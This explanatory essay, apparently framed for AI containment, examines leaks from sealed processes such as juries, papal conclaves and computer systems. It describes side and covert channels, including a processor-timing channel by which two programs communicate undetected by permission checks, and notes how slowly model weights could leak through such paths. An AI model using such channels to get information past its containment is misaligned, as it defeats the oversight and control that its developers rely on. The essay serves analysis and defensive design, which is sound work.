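# Leaks from sealed decision processes, and what they imply for containing AI systems

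## What it means for a closed process to leak

A sealed process is a group or system that works where outsiders can't reach it, either until a set time or permanently. Juries, papal conclaves, central bank committees and military planning staffs all work this way, as do many of the computing environments in which laboratories run and test AI systems. Information sometimes crosses the seal anyway. Some security engineers think it always will, while others think good design can make the leaks too small or too late to matter.

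A jury room is the simplest example. Jurors hear a case in open court, then deliberate behind a closed door until they agree or give up. The process can leak in three ways. In an outcome leak, an outsider learns the verdict before the foreman announces it. A record leak exposes the jurors' arguments and votes, which are meant to stay secret for good, and it often happens long afterwards. An inward leak brings outside information or influence into the room, such as private research, bribes or threats.

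A jury can manage one of these and fail at another. In February 2026 a Los Angeles County judge declared a mistrial after a three-week damages trial against the utility Southern California Edison, because outside analysis had entered the deliberations. According to the Daily Journal's *Judge declares mistrial after juror used spreadsheet in Edison fire case* (2026), a juror had worked on a spreadsheet on a laptop. The jurors had been ready to award sums of $1.4 million and $69,000.

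The aims also conflict. Minnesota's Rule of Evidence 606(b) stops courts from questioning jurors about their reasoning but lets them hear evidence of outside influence. The 1989 committee comment on the rule calls this a compromise between total secrecy, which would favour free discussion and final judgments, and the need for some check on what jurors do. A court that never opened the record would have trouble discovering an inward leak.

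### Telling, signalling and giving away

Often an insider tells someone. An insider is anyone with authorised access to the secret, including clerks and contractors as well as the people who decide. *Vandenberg v. Brunswick Corp* (Illinois Appellate Court, 2017) describes one such leak. Scot and Patricia Vandenberg sued Brunswick, a yacht manufacturer, after Scot fell from the upper deck of one of its yachts and broke his neck. On 9 June 2015, while the jury deliberated, Brunswick's insurer offered $25 million to settle. At 3:50 p.m. the jurors sent the judge a note asking whether they could blame the yacht's owner without blaming Brunswick. Two minutes later the judge's clerk telephoned the Vandenbergs' lawyer and told him what was in the note. The lawyer reached the insurer's adjuster at 4:03 and accepted the offer. Brunswick's lawyer first heard of the note at 4:19. At about 5 p.m. the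 jury found for Brunswick.

The clerk's call was an ordinary leak, made through a device meant for communication. The jurors' note revealed something they had not meant to share. They wanted guidance on the law, but whoever read their question could guess that they were leaning towards clearing the manufacturer. The call probably did less harm than the timetable suggests, because the Vandenbergs had decided at 3:40, before the note arrived, to take the money. The appellate court let the settlement stand, and both sides had read the note before the settlement went on the record at 4:50. Still, one trial judge found that the adjuster would have backed out had he known of the note in time. The clerk admitted speaking to the lawyer but denied telling him what the note said. A student working for the judge had overheard the call and brought the disclosure to light the next day.

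A side channel is an unintended sign of what is happening inside a closed process, which an outsider can read without help from any sender. The jurors' question in the Vandenberg case was one. A more public example came from a Los Angeles trial in which a young woman accused Meta and YouTube of addicting her to their platforms as a child. On 20 March 2026 the jurors asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl how to fill in the damages part of the verdict form. eNCA's *Jury signals tech titans on hook for social media addiction* explained that day that the form gave them no reason to reach damages unless enough of them had already found against at least one company. The plaintiff's lawyer was pleased but said he was not celebrating.

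His caution was sensible. MLex's *Meta, YouTube social media jury pondering damages* (2026) took the question to suggest that the jurors had found "the companies", plural, liable. Early the next week the jurors sent another note saying that they could not agree about one defendant, without saying which (The Jakarta Post, *US social media addiction trial jury struggles for consensus*, 2026). On 25 March they found both liable (Huamani and Ortutay, *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, 2026). MLex's reading turned out to be right, but on 20 March the jurors had apparently not finished deciding. Outsiders who read a side channel are guessing, and the decision they are guessing about may not have been made yet.

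Computers leak information in a similar way. When someone uses an AI chatbot over an encrypted connection, an eavesdropper cannot read the words but can see the size and timing of each data packet as the reply streams back. *Whisper Leak* (2025) showed that a classifier trained on those sequences can identify the topic of the user's question, even when the provider sends several words' worth of text at a time. Neither the user nor the chatbot reveals the topic to the eavesdropper on purpose. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, put such attacks in the same category as pizza deliveries to the Pentagon.

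A covert channel is a path not meant for communication that an insider deliberately uses to communicate. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) introduced the term for computer systems, but reporters had known the technique long before. In 1935, when a jury convicted Bruno Hauptmann of murdering the aviator Charles Lindbergh's infant son, court officers kept the courtroom doors locked while the foreman gave the verdict. According to Time's *Unhappy Ending*, a reporter near the front raised a red handkerchief, and a messenger at the rear door saw it and pushed a red slip of paper out at the sill. The signals worked without any writing because the two men had agreed beforehand what red would mean.

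The computing version relies on the same kind of agreement. Shmatikov's slides describe two programs that share one processor and have no permission to communicate. The sender gives up its turn on the processor immediately to send a 0 and uses its whole turn to send a 1. The receiver measures how long it waits for its own turn and records the digit. The programs exchange no files, and an administrator who checked every permission on the machine would find nothing wrong.

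The same path can be a side channel or a covert channel, depending on whether the sender intends the leak. A jury's question is a side channel if the jurors only want an answer, but a covert channel if a juror words it to tip off a friend in the gallery. Usage in computer security varies somewhat. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *covert channel* as requiring "two cooperating entities", and *Time Protection* (2018) likewise contrasts a colluding sender with an unwitting victim. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016) instead classes side channels as a special kind of covert channel.

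According to both papers, two colluding parties can send far more information through a given mechanism than an eavesdropper can learn by watching it, so the covert rate is an upper limit on the side-channel rate. Closing a path against a willing sender therefore also closes it against an unwitting one, but the reverse does not hold. For example, a question that accidentally hints at a verdict could convey the whole verdict if its wording were agreed in advance.

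### How much, and how fast

To compare a handkerchief with a processor one needs a unit. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured information by the logarithm of the number of equally likely messages from which the sender picks one. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, a word Shannon credited to the statistician J. W. Tukey:

size of the secret in bits = log₂(number of equally likely possibilities)

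A verdict of guilty or not guilty carries log₂(2), or 1 bit, of information. If a conclave chooses among 133 equally likely cardinals, the name of the winner carries log₂(133), or about 7.1 bits. Seven yes-or-no answers are therefore almost enough to identify the winner, and eight are always enough.

Possible outcomes are seldom equally likely, and what outsiders already believe reduces the information left to leak. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe the information in an event as its "surprise", the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. If outsiders all give a conviction a 90% chance, a guilty verdict carries about 0.15 bits of surprise and an acquittal 3.3, for an average of 0.47 when weighted by probability.

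Leaks can also be partial. The Los Angeles jury could find against Meta, YouTube, both or neither. If an observer thought all four outcomes equally likely, the verdict would give them 2 bits of information. The question about damages ruled out "neither", which left three possibilities, or 1.58 bits, so it revealed about 0.42 bits. Bits measure how much an outsider has learned, not what the information is worth, and a trader in Meta shares might have paid well for even this small amount.

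The other quantity is the rate of the channel. Its upper limit is the channel capacity, the greatest rate at which the channel can carry information reliably. Then:

time to leak = size of the secret ÷ rate of the channel

A channel that leaks one bit a minute reveals the verdict in a minute and the cardinal's name in about seven. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen asks how long a 512-bit encryption key, perhaps the most valuable thing on a computer, would stay secret at even one bit per second. The whole key would leak in under nine minutes. The weights of an AI model, the learned numbers needed to run a copy, are vastly larger, so a slow channel would delay a full leak substantially.

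Whether a leak is alarming depends on how long the secret has to be kept. A channel that carries one bit an hour is too slow to do harm if the foreman will announce the verdict in half an hour, but it would expose a record that has to stay closed for fifty years. Designers can therefore change the size of the secret, the rate of the leak, or the time between the decision and its announcement.

The rule can be misleading for short secrets because capacity is a long-run average. Moskowitz and Kang construct a channel in which the first bit takes one tick of the clock to send, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on, doubling each time. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is n/(2ⁿ − 1), which falls towards zero as n grows. The channel's capacity is therefore exactly zero, yet it delivers a one-bit verdict in one tick and a 4-bit message without error in 15. For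 a short secret, the division should use the rate the channel achieves at the start.

Moskowitz and Kang therefore ask designers to specify the length, transmission time and accuracy of the leaked message they will tolerate. Accuracy matters because a leaked message can be wrong. At the Hauptmann trial, the Associated Press had a man in the courtroom with a radio transmitter in his briefcase, and four buzzes meant guilty with life imprisonment. The New York *Daily News* also had a transmitter there, and used four buzzes to signal the jury's entrance. By the AP's account, its operator upstairs picked up the wrong signal, and the false sentence went out to 1,200 newspapers. Rival editors suspected that the AP was covering up a reporter's bad guess or a bribed bailiff.

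*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* makes a related distinction between systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information has escaped and systems that fail only if information escapes at a high and continuous rate. Juries and conclaves are clearly the first kind.

### Three meanings of "inevitable"

People who call side channels inevitable may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

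They may mean that *some physical trace always exists*. Jurors need light and food, for example. Shmatikov grants that a process nobody can observe cannot leak, but adds that in practice every process uses resources others can observe, such as processor time, storage or a network. Computers also give off heat, draw power and emit radio waves. Physics and careful measurement can provide evidence about this claim, and to refute it someone would have to exhibit a working process that leaves its surroundings exactly as they would have been without it. Few people would expect anyone to succeed. But little follows from the claim, since a passer-by who sees a light in the jury room can infer that the jurors are at work but not which way they lean.

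A stronger claim is that *the trace always carries usable information about the secret*. Computer scientists call the opposite condition non-interference, meaning that what outsiders can observe does not depend on the secret. One can picture the test as running the process twice, changing only the secret, and looking for any difference from outside. An attack such as *Whisper Leak* shows that one particular trace is usable, but no number of such attacks would show that every trace is. A proof that some process satisfies non-interference would count against the claim.

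According to *Time Protection* (2018), the formal methods of the day could not prove the complete absence of timing channels in any non-trivial system. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) pursued such a proof for channels that a hostile program could exploit through the processor, but excluded heat, power and radio emissions. A proof of this kind is good evidence about the channels it models, but no evidence about others.

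Moskowitz and Kang argue that designers can never wholly eliminate covert channels from many "practical" high-assurance systems, and much of their argument depends on the word "practical". Their example is a database in which a less secret program sends an instruction to a more secret one and waits for confirmation. The secret program can signal by delaying its reply. Forbidding the reply closes the channel, but then the sender never learns whether the instruction arrived. The example shows what designers give up for secrecy, but it doesn't prove that no designer could accept the loss. Millen is openly sceptical of the pessimists. He recalls a proposal for a data-sharing system with no covert channels at all, which nobody built, "probably because no potential sponsor wanted to give up the comforting cliche" that it was impossible.

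Finally, people may mean that *every sealed process will in practice suffer a breach*. This is a claim about history and human conduct, so the clerk's telephone call counts towards it even though it needed no side channel. Testing the claim requires counting the sealed processes that held as well as those that failed, and a fair count is hard to make. A jury that keeps its secret makes no news, so a collection of famous cases exaggerates the failures. Undetected leaks have the opposite effect, because they are missing from the count of failures. Lampson observed that a program that passes on confidential data generally leaves no sign of having done so, whereas one that computes wrongly at least leaves wrong answers. For many years the field had no public answer even to the narrower question of whether anyone had maliciously used a covert channel outside a laboratory. Millen reports that the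 cryptographer Bob Morris eventually answered "Yes" at a workshop, without citing any cases.

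## Sequestered juries

Most jurors go home every evening with an instruction not to read about the case or discuss it. Sequestered jurors instead stay together for the length of the trial, typically in a hotel, while court or security staff keep them away from news and reporters, as Welty explains in *Jury Sequestration*. The main aim is to stop inward leaks such as press coverage, gossip, bribes and threats. Sequestration also makes outward leaks harder, because a juror who can only telephone in front of a deputy cannot easily tell a friend how the votes stand.

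Judges decide how long and how completely to isolate jurors. Under partial sequestration, the jurors sleep at home, but staff keep them together and apart from the public during the court day. A judge in Buffalo, New York, has ordered this for the jurors who will decide whether the man convicted of the 2022 mass shooting at a Tops supermarket receives the death penalty, according to WKBW's *Tops mass shooting trial jurors to be partially sequestered, judge orders* (2026).

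### Three weeks in a Marriott

The 2013 trial of George Zimmerman, whom a Florida jury acquitted of murdering the teenager Trayvon Martin, shows how full sequestration works from day to day. The six jurors and four alternates moved into a hotel the weekend before opening statements, according to the Associated Press's *Zimmerman Jury Sequestered, Opening Statements Monday*. Staff had removed televisions, radios and all other electronics from their rooms, HuffPost reported in *Zimmerman Jurors Got Manicures, Watched Movies, Went Bowling*. Deputies returned the jurors' phones once a day to let them check voicemail and make calls with a deputy present.

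Florida courts had used similar arrangements for years. *Amended Order Governing Lodging for Sequestered Jurors* (Perry, 2001) directed one of the state's court circuits to provide a separate lounge where jurors could make approved calls and watch approved programmes while deputies monitored them.

The Zimmerman jurors spent 22 nights this way. Deputies also monitored their mail, reading matter and internet use, and took them bowling and to court-approved films. Family and friends could visit at weekends if they signed an agreement not to discuss the case. One juror later told CNN that she'd had "no clue whatsoever" of the national uproar until she returned to the hotel after the verdict and saw its car park fill with reporters and police (Los Angeles Times, *For 22 days, Zimmerman jurors lived in a law enforcement bubble*, 2013). She was only one of six jurors, but her account suggests that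 sequestration kept out even major national news.

The judge let jurors spend up to about two hours a week alone with their visitors, according to WFTV's *Sequestered Zimmerman trial jurors had alone time with family during trial*. During those visits, the court relied on a signed promise. The station's legal analyst thought two hours was more than enough time for a visitor to say something that might sway a juror, though no evidence emerged that anyone did.

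Judges accept such gaps because isolation is hard on people. When a federal court in Brooklyn tried the organised crime boss John Gotti in 1992, some of the sequestered jurors asked for conjugal visits. Judge I. Leo Glasser consulted colleagues, who were also unsure, and then let spouses visit privately at the hotel. U.S. Courts' *How Courts Care for Jurors in High Profile Cases* (2020) gives this account and describes the precautions federal judges take in such cases, including secret hotels, anonymous jurors, and changing pickup points and vehicles. Gotti had won acquittals in earlier trials, but prosecutors later proved that jury tampering and witness intimidation had tainted them. The 1992 trial had no such irregularities, and the jury convicted him on all 13 charges.

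### The people who still come in

Somebody has to drive the jurors, feed them, carry their notes to the judge and fix their equipment. In one case described by NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, jurors could not get a video to play during deliberations, so they asked for an IT technician, who came into the jury room. The defendant, Briscoe, argued that the visit had compromised the jury. A federal appeals court disagreed and left his sentence in place.

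A more serious breach occurred at the trial of Alex Murdaugh, a South Carolina lawyer convicted in March 2023 of murdering his wife and son. In May 2026 the state's Supreme Court unanimously ordered a new trial, partly because the county's clerk of court, Rebecca Hill, had suggested to jurors that they could not trust his testimony (Associated Press, *Alex Murdaugh's murder convictions overturned in South Carolina Supreme Court ruling*, 2026). The justices wrote that Hill "placed her fingers on the scales of justice", and that neither the trial judge nor the lawyers had known what she was doing (Michigan Public, *Alex Murdaugh will get a new murder trial*, 2026).

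Hill denied under oath that she had tampered with the jury, and prosecutors never charged her with it. In December 2025, however, she pleaded guilty to offences that included showing a reporter sealed photographs during the trial and lying about it afterwards (ABC News, 2026). The same official was responsible for an outward leak and, on the court's findings, an inward one. Housing jurors in a hotel does not prevent this kind of breach, because a clerk's job brings her into contact with them wherever they sleep. Full sequestration may increase the risk, since it makes jurors depend on court staff for nearly everything.

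### What jurors admit and what courts catch

Most inward leaks begin with the jurors themselves. *Jurors and New Media* (Hannaford-Agor, Trochesset and colleagues), a study by the National Center for State Courts, a US research body, analysed 260 written court opinions issued up to May 2020. In each case, someone alleged that a juror had misused the internet, a phone or social media. Internet research was the most common allegation, appearing in 187 of the opinions. The study then surveyed 867 people, mostly judges and lawyers. Of these, 200 had encountered at least one such incident in their own cases, including 91 who had encountered more than one.

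Long trials seem to be much riskier. Trials of more than ten days accounted for 19% of the incidents in the survey but 5% of trials in a national sample, while one-day trials accounted for 7% of incidents and 24% of trials. Per trial, incidents were about 13 times as common in the long trials as in the one-day trials. The comparison is rough, because the national sample covered only civil trials and most of the incidents came from criminal ones. Still, it suggests a problem for judges, because the trials in which jurors are most likely to break the rules are also the most expensive to sequester.

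Most of the incidents in the written opinions took place during deliberations, but the survey respondents said that most took place earlier, while the jury was still hearing evidence. A judge who sequesters jurors only once they start deliberating would be too late to prevent many of the incidents reported in the survey.

Hannaford-Agor and colleagues found that 41% of respondents expected jurors to misuse new media in any given trial. Only a quarter had ever come across an incident, so the researchers suggested that the true risk may be much smaller than people fear. That inference is weak because a judge can only report incidents that came to light, and the researchers found that most came to light because the juror had told other jurors, who then informed the judge or the lawyers. Jurors who looked something up and told no one would appear in neither half of the study.

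Surveying jurors directly gives different results. In 2008 Cheryl Thomas, who studies juries in England and Wales, surveyed 668 jurors from 62 trials. *Juror and Jury Use of New Media*, an earlier National Center paper by Hannaford-Agor, Rottman and Waters, reports that 13% of jurors in standard trials said they had seen internet coverage of their case, and 5% said they had looked for it. In high-profile trials, meaning those that lasted at least two weeks and drew substantial publicity, the figures were 26% and 12%.

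These percentages are for individual jurors, and one juror is enough to bring outside information into the room. If each of twelve jurors independently has a 5% chance of searching, then:

chance that at least one juror searches = 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

If each of twelve jurors has a 12% chance of searching for information about the case, the chance that at least one does is about 78%. Jurors in the same trial probably do not behave independently, because they hear the same warnings and see the same headlines. If the searchers cluster in a few trials, the 78% figure is too high. But some jurors presumably searched and did not admit it, which would make the figure too low.

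Internet-related juror misconduct appears far rarer in court records. The same paper cites a Reuters analysis that found 90 American verdicts challenged over it between 1999 and 2010, half of them in the last two years. American courts were holding roughly 150,000 jury trials a year, so that was about one challenge for every 6,700 trials in those two years. The two sets of figures come from different countries, and many searches will have been harmless or turned up nothing. But these differences would have to be enormous to explain a gap between nearly one trial in two and one in several thousand, so courts probably miss most of the misconduct.

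The recent cases fit this explanation, because in most of them the misconduct came to light when someone spoke about it. In Wales, an usher overheard a juror telling the others about the law of joint enterprise murder a week into a trial. The judge had to discharge the jury, and the juror went to prison for four months (BBC, *Juror jailed after web search halts murder trial*). In another British case, two jurors sent the judge a note saying that a third had researched the defendant. Police then found that he had also looked up the Contempt of Court Act (Crown Prosecution Service, *Former Cheshire Police officer jailed for researching a defendant*). An Australian murder trial collapsed after a juror admitted doing his own research, and the judge congratulated him for coming forward (10 News, *'Wheelie Bin' Murder Trial Aborted After Juror's Admission*). In New York, a doctor's murder conviction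 would probably have stood if an alternate juror had not telephoned a defence lawyer after the verdict to report a juror who had exchanged 7,000 text messages (New York State Bar Association, *The Juror Who Exchanged 7,000 Text Messages*).

AI chatbots give jurors a new way to do outside research. In June 2026 a prospective juror in Georgia asked ChatGPT about the murder case for which the court was choosing a jury, then shared the answer with others who were waiting. The judge held the person in contempt, sent the whole group home and postponed the trial until November (Court TV, *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case*, 2026). Sequestration that begins after jury selection would have come too late to prevent this. National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026) argues that chatbots are more dangerous than search engines, because a juror who asks about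 negligence gets a confident answer that sounds like law but may come from the wrong state or be invented. The article reported no known civil verdict overturned because of a juror's chatbot use as of the end of June 2026, but said such use had probably gone undetected.

Some courts have begun to name AI in their warnings to jurors. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Proposed Revisions to the Uniform Jury Instructions* (2025) includes a committee's recommendation to add "artificial intelligence (AI) such as ChatGPT" to the list of things jurors may not consult. The ban would apply 24 hours a day until the verdict, although nobody from the court is with the jurors for most of that time.

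### The folder on the chair

The best-documented case of accidental detection comes from Canberra. In October 2022 Bruce Lehrmann stood trial for the alleged rape of Brittany Higgins, after heavy press coverage of the case. The evidence and argument took 12 days. The jurors were not sequestered, and each day the judge, Chief Justice Lucy McCallum, sent them home with a warning not to make their own inquiries. By her count she warned them at least 17 times. She also told them that if they were learning something about the trial and she wasn't there, they should not be doing it.

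After five days of deliberation in the Lehrmann trial, the jurors had still not agreed, and the judge, McCallum, had urged them to keep trying. On the evening of 26 October, three court officers were tidying the jury room when one of them knocked a juror's document folder, a plastic box with a clear front, off a chair. As he picked it up, he saw part of the title page of an academic paper that seemed to be about sexual assault. Nobody opened the box. McCallum's staff found the paper by searching for its date and publisher, and the next morning the juror confirmed that it was the right one (McCallum 2022, *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lehrmann (No 5)*).

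The paper discussed why people make false complaints of sexual assault and why others disbelieve true ones. McCallum thought either side could have used it. The juror told her that no juror had relied on it, but she treated this with "some scepticism" and discharged the whole jury. Officers then told her that the same juror had two more papers on the subject.

The discovery depended on luck at several steps. The officer had to knock over that folder, the title page had to be facing outwards, and he had to read it and see why it mattered. No one had noticed the two other papers. If the juror had read all three at home and left them there, the officers would have found nothing, but the outside information would still have entered the room.

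Whether sequestration would have prevented the leak depends on when the juror got the papers, which McCallum's reasons do not establish. If the juror got them during the trial, full sequestration from the first day would very probably have prevented the leak, since a juror without private internet access or a printer has few ways to get an academic article. Sequestration during deliberations alone would have worked only if the juror had waited until then to look. Partial sequestration would have left the juror's evenings free. None of the three could have removed anything the juror had read before the trial. An officer checking papers at the jury room door might have caught these for far less money, but could not have stopped a juror from bringing in remembered information.

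### Rules that keep the jury room closed

After a trial, rules like Minnesota's Rule 606(b) let courts hear about outside influence on jurors but not about their reasoning, and the Murdaugh case shows how close the two can be. A judge may find out what the clerk said, but the lower court asked the jurors whether the clerk's remarks influenced their verdicts, and relied on their answers. Criminal Legal News' *South Carolina Supreme Court Announces Formal Adoption* reports that the state's Supreme Court held that this broke South Carolina's version of the rule.

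Under *Remmer v. United States*, a Supreme Court decision that NAAG discusses, American courts presume that private communication with a juror about a pending case is prejudicial unless the other side can show that it was harmless. Courts disagree about what counts as outside information. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues contrast a Texas ruling with a Florida one. The Texas court held that facts a juror digs up and passes on are not an outside influence because they come from within the jury. The Florida court reversed a verdict because a definition of "prudent" had entered the deliberations. Bringing in a research paper would clearly be a breach in Florida but perhaps not in Texas, so even a complete record of court findings would not give a count of leaks.

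Jurors in England and Wales must keep their deliberations secret. Section 8 of a 1981 Act prohibited them from disclosing what was said, according to the Law Commission's *Contempt of Court*, a consultation paper from about 2012. Judges had to tell jurors to report any concerns about one another promptly, because after the trial "it may be impossible to put matters right". The Commission accepted that nobody could know for certain how much misconduct took place.

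These rules protect free discussion and final verdicts, but the secrecy also hides breaches. In just over half of the 260 opinions, the trial judge learned of the incident only after the trial, when a new trial is the only remedy left. Breaches are also hard to study. As Hannaford-Agor, Rottman and Waters point out, no American court would let jurors do online research for a randomised experiment, and a survey after the trial depends on jurors admitting that they broke the rules. Researchers can rarely look for leaks in market prices, as economists do with central banks, because few verdicts have a related market.

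The failures that surface are also a biased sample, because they are found only when someone has a reason to look. In September 2026 a Massachusetts judge declared a mistrial in the case of Lindsay Clancy, accused of murdering her three children, after eleven of the twelve jurors were ready to clear her of criminal responsibility. Her lawyer then asked the court to investigate the twelfth. *Lindsay Clancy's attorney asks judge to investigate the lone juror* (Casey, 2026) reports that the motion alleged he had used a phone during deliberations and sought a record of his calls and texts for each day. The allegation is unproven. If it is true, phone records could show it without anyone asking what the jurors said to each other, which makes them promising evidence. But the defence had no reason to request the records of the eleven jurors who agreed with it.

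### Paying for the seal

Without a measured leak rate, nobody can say how many leaks sequestration prevents, but its costs are easier to estimate. Welty cites estimates of nearly $3 million for the jury that tried O. J. Simpson and $360,000 for the Casey Anthony trial. The Zimmerman jury cost much less, at $33,000 for food, lodging and entertainment. The sheriff's office put its other costs for that trial, including overtime and equipment, at $320,000. If a retrial had cost the same amount, cutting the chance of a mistrial by about ten percentage points would have justified the $33,000. The true threshold could be higher, since some of the overtime presumably paid for guarding the jurors, or lower, since the sheriff's figure leaves out the lawyers and the court.

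The main objection to sequestration is the burden on jurors, not the money. Jurors are kept from their families and jobs for weeks and lose their privacy, and the Simpson jurors revolted against the restrictions. According to a *Slate* article that Welty cites, judges have largely given up on sequestration because jurors dislike it and tend to drop out, citing personal hardship. That could also harm the jury by leaving only people who can manage a long absence. The National Center for State Courts has advised judges to use sequestration only in the most serious cases and for the shortest possible time.

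The case for sequestration is strongest when outsiders are actively trying to reach the jurors. Gotti's earlier trials had shown that this threat was real, and guards and secret hotels keep bribers and intimidators away from the jury. Publicity on the scale of the Zimmerman trial also justifies sequestration, because jurors at home could hardly have avoided it. The case is weaker against a curious juror. Full isolation would probably work, but it confines everyone for weeks to stop one person from looking something up, and judges can first try less burdensome measures, such as collecting phones and explaining why the rule exists. More than half of the judges and lawyers in the National Center's survey rated each of the common preventive measures effective, though they too had no baseline to judge against.

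Partial sequestration is the usual compromise, and it mostly addresses the first kind of threat. Judge Anna Brown used it in Oregon for the trials over the 2016 armed occupation of a wildlife refuge, when the defendants' supporters were making persistent threats. She told U.S. Courts that it "may be the only way to ensure jurors are not at risk". Her jurors wore numbered badges, and those who lived close enough could sleep at home. She also lets jurors keep their phones, as long as they do not use them in the courtroom or to look up the case.

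## Papal conclaves

The cardinals who elect a pope live much like a fully sequestered jury, without news, telephones or visitors until they agree. Church law aims to keep the winner's name secret until the announcement, and the voting secret forever unless a pope allows its disclosure. In May 2025, 133 cardinals took about 24 hours to choose Robert Prevost, who became Leo XIV. His name seems not to have leaked before the announcement, but accounts of the voting were in print within four days.

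The isolation of electors and the secret ballot have separate histories, according to *Cultures of Secrecy in the Early Modern Papal Conclave*. Gregory X, who took office after a vacancy that lasted from 1268 to 1271, ordered future electors to stay in one locked room, on shrinking rations, until they agreed. ("Conclave" comes from the Latin *cum clave*, "with a key".) Secret ballots became compulsory only in the early 1620s. By then many cardinals wanted protection from vindictive popes and from kings who told them how to vote. Secret ballots prevented a king from checking whether a cardinal had obeyed him.

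Early modern conclaves leaked constantly. About 350 people lived alongside the cardinals at the conclave of 1549–50, including French and Spanish agents. Men with permission to leave carried letters out in their boots, and servants carved holes in the walls to talk through. Officials spent hours searching the food for messages, some of which were baked into bread. Brokers took bets in Rome's squares, and the steady supply of leaked news kept the betting going. Medieval conclaves apparently leaked less because they had fewer electors, who had less reason to report to outsiders and seldom stayed inside long enough to be tempted.

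### Locks and consciences

John Paul II set the present rules in *Universi Dominici Gregis* (1996), a papal law that his successor amended in 2013. During the election the cardinals sleep in a guesthouse inside Vatican City, the Domus Sanctae Marthae, and vote in the Sistine Chapel. Officials close both buildings to outsiders and keep people away from the cardinals on the route between them. The cardinals may not write letters, telephone anyone, read newspapers or watch television, though a small committee of cardinals can permit an urgent message. Technicians search the chapel for hidden recorders and transmitters, and nobody may bring one in.

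Each cardinal writes a name on a ballot paper, disguising his handwriting as far as possible. Three scrutineers, who are cardinals chosen by lot, open the papers, and the third reads every name aloud so that the other cardinals can keep a tally. A candidate needs two thirds of the votes. Before the cardinals leave the chapel, the scrutineers burn the papers and any notes the cardinals have made. The only written record that survives is a list of the results of each ballot, which goes into an archive in a sealed envelope. Only a pope can authorise anyone to open it.

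The closed doors, the searches and the burning of notes are physical barriers that work to some extent whatever the cardinals want. But notes can be burned only if the cardinals hand them over. Once the cardinals go home, secrecy depends on their oaths, because no barrier stops them from talking.

Support staff at a conclave also swear an oath of secrecy. Two days before the 2025 conclave, the Vatican gathered the cleaners, cooks, doctors, drivers and lift operators to take it (AP, *Ahead of the conclave, Vatican staff take a vow of secrecy*, 2025). One article of John Paul II's law made automatic excommunication the penalty for staff who broke the oath, but the oath itself left the punishment to the next pope. Benedict XVI wrote automatic excommunication into the oath in *Normas Nonnullas* (2013).

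The cardinals promise secrecy during and after the election, but the law sets no penalty for a cardinal who talks. John Paul II only placed a grave burden on their consciences. CanonLaw.info's *Violating conclave secrecy* (2005) made this point after a journalist claimed that cardinals risked excommunication. Benedict's amendment changed the staff's oath but not the cardinals'. A canon lawyer quoted in Cathcon's *Canon lawyer believes leading supporter of Pope in Conclave violated the oath* (2013) described the cardinals' oath as binding only in conscience. The harshest penalty therefore applies to cooks and drivers, who are outside the chapel during the voting, and not to the cardinals, who hear every vote.

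### A phone in the chapel

The Vatican added electronic barriers in 2025. At 3 p.m. on 7 May it switched off the mobile phone transmitters on its territory, except those covering St Peter's Square, according to NDTV's *Vatican To Cut Phone Signal During Conclave To Elect New Pope* (2025). *Vatican to deactivate mobile phone signal ahead of secret meeting*, by Braithwaite, Danaher and Lamb, reported that it also planned to put signal jammers around the chapel. The cardinals had to leave their phones behind.

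One cardinal forgot he had his phone with him at the conclave that elected Pope Leo. Security officials picked up the signal of an active phone inside the chapel as the cardinals prepared for their first vote, according to Reuters' *Cardinal found with phone during secret conclave to elect Pope Leo* (2026). The journalist Elisabetta Piqué says in O'Reilly's *Inside the Sistine Chapel during the conclave* (2026) that someone had to knock on the chapel door to warn them. One of the older cardinals then found the phone in his pocket and gave it up. The press reports rest on a book by Piqué and her husband Gerard O'Connell, both Vatican correspondents. Nothing in their account suggests that the cardinal had used the phone or meant to.

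A jammer drowns out the signals a phone needs to make calls or send messages, but it doesn't alert anyone to the phone. A separate detector alerts the guards but doesn't block signals. In this case the detector worked, and the cardinal surrendered the phone before the voting began.

It is less clear whether the jammers worked. Reuters describes the signal as an active mobile connection. A phone normally transmits to a mobile network only after it has found one, so if that is accurate, either the jamming had a gap or nobody had turned it on yet. But reporters may have used "connection" to mean any radio signal from the phone. If the detector had missed a phone whose owner did want to report the result, the jammers would have been the main obstacle left.

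A phone with its radios off would probably have escaped both safeguards. Its owner could not have sent out the winner's name that day, but he could have recorded the voting and carried the recording home. The Vatican's only defenses against this were the ban on devices and any checks at the door, and the forgotten phone had already got past those. The oath didn't keep that phone out either, because the cardinal apparently didn't know he was breaking a rule.

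### Reading the smoke

The cardinals signal the result of voting with smoke, black for a failed vote and white for an election. USCCB's *Creation, Last Judgment, stoves* (2025) explains that one stove burns the ballots and a second adds chemicals to colour the smoke. The cardinals intend the colour to give the crowd one bit of information. The timing of the smoke also depends on what happened inside, so it is a side channel.

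On the first evening, when the cardinals vote only once, the black smoke came at about nine o'clock, roughly two hours later than expected. Outsiders knew that a long meditation by the preacher Cardinal Raniero Cantalamessa was part of the reason. Clerical Whispers (2025) reported months later that the phone had also caused some of the delay. O'Reilly blames a cardinal who put in two ballot papers, but that happened on the second day, according to an excerpt from the book in the Catholic magazine America. People in the square could see that the smoke was late, but they could not tell whether the cause was a long sermon or a security breach.

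The second day's smoke was somewhat easier to interpret. The cardinals vote up to twice each morning and twice each afternoon, and when the first vote of a session fails, they burn its papers together with those of the second. Smoke in the middle of a session therefore suggests that they have elected someone.

On the afternoon of 8 May, an extra ballot paper delayed the smoke. The scrutineers counted 134 papers from 133 electors in the fourth ballot, because Cardinal Carlos Osoro had accidentally put in two. The rules required the cardinals to burn the papers unread and vote again. An observer timing the vote could reasonably have decided that it had failed when no smoke appeared by the time a single successful vote should have produced it.

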